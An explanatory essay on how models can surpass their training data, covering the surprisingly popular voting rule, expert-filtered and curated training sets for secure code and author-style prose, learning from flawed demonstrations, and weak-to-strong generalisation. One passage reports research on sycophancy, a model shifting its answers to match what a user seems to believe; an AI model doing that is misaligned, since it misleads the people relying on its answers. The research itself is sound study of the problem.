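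In the main example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, probably because they know it as a large and historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by imagining two possible worlds. In the actual world, 60% of people say yes. In a world where Philadelphia was the capital, 90% would. People know both figures but not which world they are in. Suppose they start out thinking the two worlds equally likely and treat their own inclination as evidence. Someone inclined to say yes then thinks there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. Someone inclined to say no thinks the chance is 20% and predicts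 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% say yes. "No" gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 27%, so the rule picks it.

The general proof has the same structure. The right answer gets more votes in the world where it is right than it would in the other world. Every prediction is a weighted average of those two figures, so on average people underestimate the vote for the right answer.

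This requires a very large group whose members reason by Bayes' rule, share the same background beliefs and know how the vote would split in each possible world. People must report honestly, and each person's private evidence must be independent of everyone else's, given the truth. The rule also can't go beyond the group's evidence, so if that evidence is misleading, the rule may pick a wrong answer that fits it. With more than two options, several answers can get more votes than people predicted, so the method needs a more complicated vote count.

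Confidence can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal respondents cast the same votes with the same confidence, although the right answer is yes to one and no to the other.

Across 490 two-choice items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals, but each of those questions named the state's largest city, which encourages the kind of mistake the rule corrects. On general knowledge, it made 14% fewer.

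In one test, art professionals judged whether twentieth-century works would sell for more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but a majority was right only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price with only about 25% of the votes.

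Ordinary demonstrations contain no such predictions. A programmer's file shows how they built a query but doesn't show how they think other people build theirs. A developer could survey programmers, but the result would depend on how well they know each other's habits. Suppose the 70% who join strings expect 90% of programmers to do so. If the 30% who use parameters expect 70% to join strings, the average prediction is 84%, and parameters win. If the 30% work in careful teams and expect only 10% to join strings, the average is 66%, and the unsafe method wins.

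### Using the rule with language models

Researchers have tried to obtain the missing predictions from models. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapts the principle to text from a single model and reports gains of up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. The method did not help in every case, and patterns in the benchmark's answers may account for some of the gain.

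The rule has done worse when several models vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the predictions from how often the models' answers coincided over many questions. In a simulation of four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-choice questions, the surprisingly popular rule scored 79.9%, against 85.1% for a majority vote. But the simulated models made errors independently, so there was no shared misconception to correct. The estimates also averaged over all the questions, so they couldn't show that a particular question was misleading, as the people who knew about Harrisburg could.

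An inverted form of the rule, which is based on what the models would have predicted had they given other answers, scored 90.5% in the same simulation. Errors shared by real models were much harder to correct. Four real models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On questions where at least two of them chose the same wrong option, the majority was right 17.2% of the time and the inverted rule 18.7%. Weighting the models by their estimated accuracy raised this to 24.8%.

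*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested the surprisingly popular rule on code review. Four models judged 871 items, and the rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A likely reason is that the models share much of their training data, so a model that is right may have little evidence that the others lack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

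A minority of models may still have the right answer when the majority is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With 15 models answering, the 98.4% probably includes some lucky guesses. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues found that polling gave no consistent gain across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of sampling an answer.

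Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had more success when they made surprising popularity a training reward. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of responses from the model, each with an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer. A response that gives answer k earns

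$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

plus a second term that rewards accurate predictions. Here x̄_k is the share of the group that gave answer k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. With the Philadelphia figures, "no" would earn about 0.42 from the first term and "yes" about −0.20. Training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

Under pressure from a user, the original model changed its answer 23% of the time and was right 80% of the time. After training, it changed its answer 4% of the time and was right 93% of the time, although the reward never used the correct answers. Removing the reward's term for accurate predictions eliminated the benefit. But a different reward that needs no predictions also worked, so Mytsyk and colleagues suspect the improvement comes from rewarding rarer answers more.

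The minority in this experiment is the share of the model's own samples that resist the user's pressure. The reward can make those answers more common, but it compares them with the model's other answers, not with the facts. If the model would give the same wrong answer without pressure, its samples contain little evidence of the mistake.

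## Training on examples chosen by experts

Voting and surprising popularity only compare answers with each other, whereas an expert who knows the task can mark the string-joining queries as unsafe however common they are. The simplest way to use that judgement is to change the training data without changing the training method. The model still learns to match the frequencies in its data, but the data is now a set that experts have chosen.

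The developer first defines what counts as a good example. For code, the definition might require that a user's text is never inserted into a database command. Experts then label a sample of demonstrations using this definition, or write new demonstrations that meet it. The developer can fine-tune the model directly on a few thousand good examples. If there are billions of documents to sort, the developer instead trains a classifier, a small model that predicts the experts' labels, and keeps the documents it scores highly. Finally, the developer tests the trained model on new tasks, preferably with judges or tools that were not used to choose the data.

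### How much a filter changes

Suppose a share s of the database queries are safe, and a filter keeps a proportion a of the safe ones and b of the unsafe ones. The safe share of what remains is

$$s' = \frac{as}{as + b(1-s)}$$

A filter that makes mistakes in both directions can still reverse the model's default. If 300 of 1,000 queries are safe, and a filter keeps 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, then 270 safe and 140 unsafe queries remain. The safe share rises from 30% to 66%. At temperature 1, a model trained on the filtered data would still write an unsafe query about a third of the time, but the safe version is now the most likely output, so the model almost always writes it near temperature zero.

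The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The filter affects the safe share only through the ratio a/b. The ratio is 4.5 for this filter, and anything above 7/3 would have made the safe query the majority. A weak filter that keeps 60% of the safe queries and 50% of the unsafe ones raises the safe share only to 34%. One that keeps half of each leaves it at 30% and discards half the data. Running the same filter again doesn't help, because whatever passed the first time will pass again.

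Rare practices are much harder to make the default. If only 1% of programmers wrote safe queries, the good filter would raise their share to 4.3%, and making safe queries the default would take a ratio above 99.

The calculation is the same as for tags, with "passed the filter" in place of a comment such as "secure code". Unlike a model trained with tags, a model trained on filtered data produces the better version without being asked, but it learns nothing from the rejected examples.

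The ratio can also fall below one if the filter measures the wrong thing. Building a query by joining strings is unsafe, but the code is short and readable. A filter for readability might therefore keep 60% of the unsafe queries and 50% of the safe ones, which would lower the safe share to 26%.

### Filtering the web

To build FineWeb-Edu, a dataset released in 2024, the company Hugging Face had Llama 3 score about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to reproduce the scores, ran the classifier over 15 trillion tokens of web text and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. With the same amount of training, filtering raised a small model's accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

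Here a language model judged the pages by following written instructions, so the human contribution was the definition of quality. That definition favoured material suitable for schools, and the gains came on tests that resemble school exams. It did not cover whether the code on a page was secure, and tutorials are one of the places where programmers learn the insecure practice of building database queries by joining strings.

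There is similarly little evidence on whether filtering a code model's training data for properties close to readability improves those properties in the code it writes. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, developers of large pretraining pipelines use such filters but report only whether the resulting models write code that works. The review cites one study that did measure the effect, which found that selecting and cleaning the training data raised the generated code's score on a maintainability index, while adding synthetic data lowered it.

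### Small curated sets

LIMA (2023) was an early sign that a small set of examples might be enough. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, some from internet forums and some written by the researchers. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In a test on a smaller model, 2,000 forum answers filtered for quality produced better results than 2,000 unfiltered ones, and using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no further improvement.

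A thousand examples can't teach a model much about the world. The developers argued that the model had learned nearly everything in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly taught it which style of answer to give. If so, a small curated set works by changing which of its existing abilities the model uses by default.

*SecPI* (2026) is a more recent case that fits this explanation. It fine-tuned reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on about 1,300 examples of reasoning about security. For QwQ, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on a test called CWEval, but only from 18.4% to 22.0% on BaxBench, a harder test. The models were not told to consider security during these tests. Their gains seem to come from applying knowledge they already had, and the small gain on BaxBench suggests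 that this knowledge, or the ability to apply it in longer programs, is limited.

### Training on one author's books

Writing is a harder test of the method because no tool can check whether prose is good. Language models also have a recognisably bad default style, full of clichés and over-explained emotion. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025, revised 2026) compared two ways of improving on this style. One was to show a model good examples in the prompt, and the other was to fine-tune it on everything a good author had published.

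The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, with the help of five doctoral students in English literature. They also recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of these writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style, which produced 150 human passages. Their instructions contained 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage by that author. The writers had no deadline and earned $75 per passage.

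In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each extract. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. They left the passages the test was based on out of the training data.

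Readers saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In a separate task, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to the author's style. The 28 MFA writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in writing. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

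The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 8.16 in favour of the AI does not mean that readers chose it eight times as often. If they chose the AI passage a share p of the time, the ratio compares the AI's odds of winning with the human's:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

So an odds ratio of 8.16 means readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time. The table gives the shares, with odds ratios in brackets. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the shares for fine-tuning, and the shares for prompting are approximations calculated from the formula.

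| Readers | AI method | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompting | 29% (0.16) | 27% (0.13) |
| General | Prompting | 51% (1.06) | 57% (1.82) |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuning | 74% (8.16) | 58% (1.87) |
| General | Fine-tuning | 80% (16.65) | 70% (5.42) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both style and quality. The change was large for style, but the experts only slightly preferred the AI on quality. The 95% confidence interval for the quality odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.02, corresponds to choosing the AI about 52% to 63% of the time.

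The results were fairly consistent across authors. Readers as a whole chose the AI more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors on style and 28 on quality, although the quality result was statistically clear for only 21. The amount of text an author had published made little difference. In an interview for UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon named the novelist Tony Tulathimutte as one whose style the model still struggled to match. He suggested that Tulathimutte's small output was one reason, but the study's finding on corpus size counts against that. He also suggested that Tulathimutte's internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to reproduce without making them bland, which seems more likely.

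Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs that a machine had written the text. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither misclassified a human passage. The experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram rated as more machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. This is direct evidence that training on selected data can move a model away from stale phrasing, whereas including twenty good extracts in the prompt did not.

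Training a model on one author's work and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with about $25,000 for the MFA writers at the study's rates. The $81 does not cover the planning and editing needed to turn short passages into a book.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI passage in 62.2% after it was fine-tuned. This appears to be the same experiment rather than further support, because the two papers have the same ethics approval number, the same number of writers and the same numbers of passage pairs. The percentages differ mainly because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which pushes results further from 50%. They also used a smaller group of 131 general readers.

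### Whom the model beat

The fine-tuned models beat MFA writers who were imitating an author, but the study does not show that they beat the author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say they left out that comparison because readers might recognise the original passage or find it online. Testing for transcendence would require comparing the models with the author, who was their demonstrator, unlike the MFA writers.

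The writers were also at a disadvantage. Most were MFA candidates aged 25 to 35, writing in another author's voice for $75. They could choose which authors to imitate and may have known the books well, but the study gave them only 20 extracts. Fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompts. A writer who had spent months with an author's complete works might have done better. Imitating an author well is also different from writing well in one's own voice, which is what most writers try to do.

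Both sides worked from content that came from the original author, so the test barely measured invention or plot. For each of the 30 authors, it also used only one passage from a fine-tuned model, paired with three human ones. Nobody has shown that the advantage would last over a whole novel. Dhillon expects models to imitate voice in longer works before they can keep a plot and characters consistent.

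Still, the models exceeded typical practice in a meaningful sense. GPT-4o's usual prose lost clearly to that of trained writers, but after training on better demonstrations, the same model was at least level with them. The information about which writing to imitate came from the choice of books. Prize juries, critics and the doctoral students had already judged these authors worth imitating, and the training algorithm only had to copy them.

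### Fine-tuning on secure code

For code, a project's history already records the useful choices. When programmers repair a security flaw, the history stores the file before and after the change, so each repair provides a pair of demonstrations with the better one marked.

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, used such pairs in a method called SafeCoder. They searched hundreds of millions of changes on GitHub for likely security repairs, then used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw, to confirm that each change had fixed one. One pair differs only in the length of an encryption key, which the repair increased from 1,024 bits to 2,048. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote an instruction that either version would satisfy.

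Most of the text in such a pair is identical, and training on all of it would spend most of the effort on code that has nothing to do with security. SafeCoder therefore counts only the tokens that differ, about 9% of the total on average. Its loss for a pair is

$$-\sum_{t \in S} \log P(o_t^{\mathrm{sec}}) \;-\; \sum_{t \in V} \log\big(1 - P(o_t^{\mathrm{vul}})\big)$$

where S and V are the positions of the differing tokens in the secure and vulnerable versions, and each probability depends on the instruction and the preceding code. The first sum is ordinary imitation of the repair. The second penalises the model for giving probability to the flaw.

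In the database example, suppose a single token decides between the two methods and the model gives the safe one probability s. Both terms then equal −ln s, so the loss is −2 ln s, which is lowest at s = 1. With ordinary imitation of all programmers, the loss was lowest at s = 0.3. Half the versions in the pairs are unsafe, but the training penalizes the model for giving them probability, so their frequency no longer keeps s below 1.

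He and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary instruction data to preserve the models' other abilities. Across six models, the share of secure programs rose from about 60% to about 90%, while scores on general tests changed little. The main reason for caution is that CodeQL both selected the training pairs and graded the results, so a model could learn to avoid only the flaws that CodeQL detects.

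Simpler versions of the idea have worked less well. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024; journal version July 2026), Li, Rabbi and colleagues collected 4,900 security repairs to C and C++ projects. They fine-tuned two models of about seven billion parameters on the repaired code alone, without the flawed versions as examples to avoid, and tested the models on 26 tasks in each language, with 30 attempts per task. Training on entire files raised the share of secure programs by less than three percentage points at best. Training on only the functions or blocks around each repair raised it more, at best from 56.0% to 62.4% in C and from 59.7% to 65.1% in C++.

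Even these figures overstate the method's benefit, because they count only programs that compile. In the best C++ case, the number of programs that compiled fell from 643 to 527 out of 780, and the number that both compiled and were secure fell from 384 to 343. Li and colleagues found that most of the failures they examined came from errors such as using undefined names. Presumably the model had learned names and habits from the projects in its training data along with the repairs. A different fine-tuning technique, which adjusts fewer parameters, avoided the problem in C++ and raised the number of secure programs that compiled from 384 to 421.

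The contrast with SafeCoder suggests that choosing good files is not enough if the lesson is a small part of each file. The two studies also used different models and tests, which may explain some of the gap. Li and colleagues did not check that each change fixed a flaw, and He and colleagues warn that changes labelled as security repairs often include unrelated edits.

Examples that experts write for training avoid that problem. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) wrote secure programs by hand in four languages and used them to fine-tune four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fine-tuning reduced the total severity of weaknesses in the models' code by 76% to 83%, depending on the model. The best prompting method, in which the model first wrote its own instructions for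 secure coding, reduced it by 53% to 69% in the same models.

However, the hand-written programs solved the same ten scenarios that the researchers used for testing. The result shows that models can learn to reproduce good answers to familiar problems, but it is weak evidence about new ones. Fine-tuning eliminated SQL injection, the flaw in the database example, but so did prompting. The models could evidently already write safe queries and only needed prompting to do so. Limiting how often a user can call a service and checking user input properly were harder to teach, and some of the repairs introduced new weaknesses.

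Training on expert-chosen examples also has practical drawbacks. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) notes that retraining all of a model's parameters on a narrow dataset can make it lose other skills, and that every new model family needs its own training run. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a shift in security training from curated repairs to synthetic data and then to reinforcement learning, which rewards secure code directly.

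### Learning from the rejected examples

SafeCoder's second term shows that a model can learn from a bad demonstration if it is labeled as bad. Research on robots and other control tasks has developed this idea further, because expert demonstrations there are expensive and clumsy ones are plentiful. Researchers usually start with a small set of expert recordings and a large set of mixed quality, and try to train a model on the large set without copying its mistakes.

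One common approach, a softer kind of filter, weights each recorded action by how expert it looks. Weighting safe queries at 0.9 and unsafe ones at 0.2 would lead the ideal imitator to the same 66% as keeping 90% of the safe queries and 20% of the unsafe ones. But a single weight does not indicate what was wrong with an action or what would have been better.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, replaced the weight with a short description in words. For each recorded action, a program states how far the task has progressed, whether the action is a good one, and how the movement should change. In a task where a robot arm pushes two blocks into place, the description might indicate which block to approach next. A language model learns to predict these descriptions from both good and bad recordings. The researchers then freeze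 it and use it to train the controller, which has two goals: to match the expert's action, and to choose actions that would earn the same description as the expert's. The second part of the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell(\text{controller}) - \ell(\text{expert})\big)$$

where ℓ measures how surprising the expert's description would be, given the action taken. The penalty disappears once the controller's actions fit the description as well as the expert's do.

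Yang and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated tasks, including parking a car and inserting a peg into a hole. They report that it consistently did better than earlier methods that used weights or rewards. It also worked despite some mistakes in deciding which recordings were expert.

The program assembles the descriptions from prepared phrases using measurements such as the distance to an object, so they are less like a coach's advice than they sound. People had to work out in advance which measurements matter in each task, which is feasible for parking a car but much harder for writing an essay. The bad recordings help the controller get closer to the expert's level, but the loss doesn't reward it for exceeding that level.

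### When the experts are wrong

Selection adds only the selectors' judgment, including their mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of doctors prescribe the better of two drugs because of a recent trial that most of their colleagues haven't read. Reviewers who share the majority's habits might approve half of the notes that mention the better drug and 90% of the others. Filtering would then reduce the better drug's share of the notes from 10% to about 6%. An error shared by experts is more damaging here than one shared by ordinary demonstrators, because the filter removes many of the examples that were right.

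In the writing study, the results depended heavily on who judged the passages. General readers slightly preferred the quality of the prompted AI passages, while MFA-trained readers chose the human ones nearly three-quarters of the time. A filter trained on the general readers' choices would have kept more of the prose that the experts considered stale. It would also have been noisy, since general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Agreement among the experts was moderate, so even their labels depend partly on who is on the panel. After learning which passages were AI-generated, one expert admitted to looking mainly for readability and worried about having passed over more unusual writing. Raters' preference for familiar text also affects training on comparisons.

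Selection also reduces variety. The example filter discards 59% of the database code, and FineWeb-Edu discarded more than 90% of its web text. Some of the discarded material is good work in an unusual form, such as a safe query for an old database system missing from the experts' sample. Narrower data also has fewer independent demonstrators whose mistakes can cancel out. Chakrabarty and colleagues handled the problem by training 30 separate models, each of which only had to write like one author.

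Filtering also fails when s is zero, because s' is then zero however good the filter is. Experts can then write the missing demonstrations, as Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues did for secure code. This works as long as someone can do the task well and has time to do it repeatedly. On harder tasks there may be no such person, and the available supervisors may know less about the task than the model does.

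## Weak-to-strong generalisation: learning from a less capable supervisor

In experiments, a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels often becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. It happens even though the supervisor labels some examples wrongly, and a model that fit the labels perfectly would repeat those mistakes. The labels show the model which task to do, and most of the skill comes from its pretraining.

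### Three models and one score

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small model supervise a large one.

The experiment needs three models. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model, which the researchers fine-tune on correct labels for half of the training examples. It then labels the other half and gets some of them wrong. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that learns from these flawed labels and never sees the correct ones. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels to show how well it could do with perfect supervision. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

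$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

PGR depends on the ceiling as well as the student. With a ceiling of 80%, the same student would have a PGR of 0.75. PGR also doesn't show which of the supervisor's mistakes the student avoids. The student could have gained its 15 points by avoiding the supervisor's occasional slips while keeping every misconception.

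### Language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The models gave yes-or-no answers on 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, sentiment and science. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. PGR was above 0.2 even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student, and often above 0.5 for the largest students.

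Chess puzzles gave mixed results. The student trained on the supervisor's preferred moves and had to find the best move in a position. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, so bad labels can suppress skill that a model already has. Going in smaller steps, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results. This did little for the language tasks and nothing for the third kind of task, reward modelling.

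A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. In this task, the student had to predict which of two answers a person had preferred, using data collected for ChatGPT. PGR was only about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2. Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. This task is the closest to how developers use human supervision, so the poor result matters more than the good results on language tasks. The "correct" labels were also people's preferences, so even a student with a PGR of 1 would only match human judgement, including any mistakes that the labellers shared.

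### Rewarding confident disagreement

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that when a student learns to match a weak teacher's outputs, the weak teacher itself, or something derived from it, gets the best possible score. With unlimited data, the performance gap recovered (PGR) should therefore be zero.

Students do better than this because training stops early. When the gap between the models was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the examples. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without.

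Their alternative was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. For a yes-or-no question x, let f(x) be the student's probability of yes and f_w(x) the supervisor's. Let f̂_t(x) be the student's own answer rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

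where CE is the cross-entropy and α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets. This is equivalent to training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)f_w(x) + αf̂_t(x). Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Take a database query that is open to SQL injection, and let the question be whether it is safe. The supervisor gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.9. With α at 0.75 and a threshold of one half, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.23, so the student keeps its correct answer. But if the student had started at 0.7, the target would be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.98. The loss strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, so it makes a mistake that the two models share worse. (Burns and colleagues actually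 set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as yes, which works only if they know roughly how common each answer is.)

On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a GPT-2-level model was roughly as accurate as a GPT-3.5-level model. The loss slightly reduced performance for smaller students.

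EleutherAI, an open research group, repeated the language experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The basic effect held up, with a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but the methods meant to strengthen it mostly did not reliably help. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, though the average gain was not statistically significant. This doesn't clearly contradict the earlier result, because Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from the confidence loss at about these model sizes. Relabelling the data with the student's own predictions and training a fresh copy gave no consistent gain, and neither did dropping the 10% of labels that fitted worst with the student's internal activity.

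### Why a student can beat its labels

Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 queries as safe or unsafe and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, a student can reproduce them only by memorising 200 separate exceptions, which don't help it predict the reviewer's next mistake. The simplest way to fit most of the labels is to learn what makes a query safe. But if the reviewer wrongly approves every query that joins strings inside a login page, one short rule accounts for all 200 mistakes, and a student can learn it as easily as the correct rule.

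Burns and colleagues tested this difference on SciQ, a set of science questions, with simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it perfectly. The student then did little better than its supervisor. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, so training removed the noise but kept the supervisor's errors. Majority voting has the same limit, because it doesn't remove mistakes that the voters share.

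Random label flips are easier to overcome than a small model's real mistakes, which are partly predictable. The student also needs a bias towards the right concept, which pretraining seems to provide. On a sample of language tasks, a simple classifier trained on correct labels could predict the right answer from the large model's activations 72% of the time. Fine-tuning the large model on weak labels made the right answer easier to extract, raising the accuracy of the same kind of classifier to 78%, close to the 82% reached after fine-tuning on correct labels.

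The student and supervisor may also know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether this difference explains how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses a simple mathematical model to show that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its supervisor while relying on pretraining for parts that the supervisor can't capture.

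Two theory papers from 2026 examine the role of pretraining more closely. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat pretraining as finding the main direction in which the data varies. They assume that this direction nearly matches the concept the task requires, and that the supervisor's systematic error is fairly small. A student that starts from random settings then learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. A pretrained student starts close enough to the right concept for training to pull it closer. Its error falls and then levels off, and the bound on the final error includes the term

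$$\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here φ bounds how far the supervisor's systematic mistakes distort the training signal, and μ measures how strongly the correct answer attracts the student. Further training doesn't remove this term.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with one-billion-parameter models as supervisors. The students judged whether chatbot answers were helpful or harmless. About the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Later students beat it, and then the gains levelled off. Pretraining improves nearly everything about a model, so this alone can't show that knowledge of the right concept was responsible. However, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the model's internal activations predicted success better than pretraining loss did, which fits that explanation.

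Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has narrowed the candidates for the right concept to a small family, and that the supervisor has already learned the concept almost exactly. The student can then identify it from relatively few weakly labelled examples while keeping its other skills. The supervisor's error limits the student's guaranteed accuracy on the concept itself. The theory explains how imperfect labels can bring out knowledge the student already has, but it doesn't cover supervisors with serious misconceptions.

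### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a simple account of which mistakes a student inherits. They measure squared error, and they assume a student that keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only how to combine them. The supervisor's error has two parts: e∥, which some combination of those features can reproduce, and e⊥, which none can. In the simplest case, the errors of the two models are

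$$\text{supervisor} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student wins if the part it can't reproduce is larger than A. With A = 2, a supervisor whose error of 5 consists of 1 that the student can reproduce and 4 that it can't leaves the student with an error of 3. If the proportions are the other way round, the student's error is 6, although the supervisor is exactly as accurate as before. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) had already linked the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor.

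Adding more supervisors doesn't fix errors they share. Three reviewers might each rate every query built by joining strings two points too safe, on top of their individual slips. Their ratings would look the same if none had this bias and the queries really were two points safer. Comparing the reviewers reveals only where they differ. Li and Cai prove that two such possibilities can remain indistinguishable even with unlimited unlabelled data, although different supervisors deserve more weight in each. A limited number of correct labels can settle which supervisors to trust, and the number needed grows with the number of supervisors, not with the size of the student. Li and Cai's experiments used only synthetic data, and the results may not carry over exactly to students that change their features during training.

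Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the kind of data changed, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors while it trains the student. On unfamiliar data it beat other methods by more than 30%, and it gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. This weighting helps when some supervisors are better than others, but not when they all make the same mistake.

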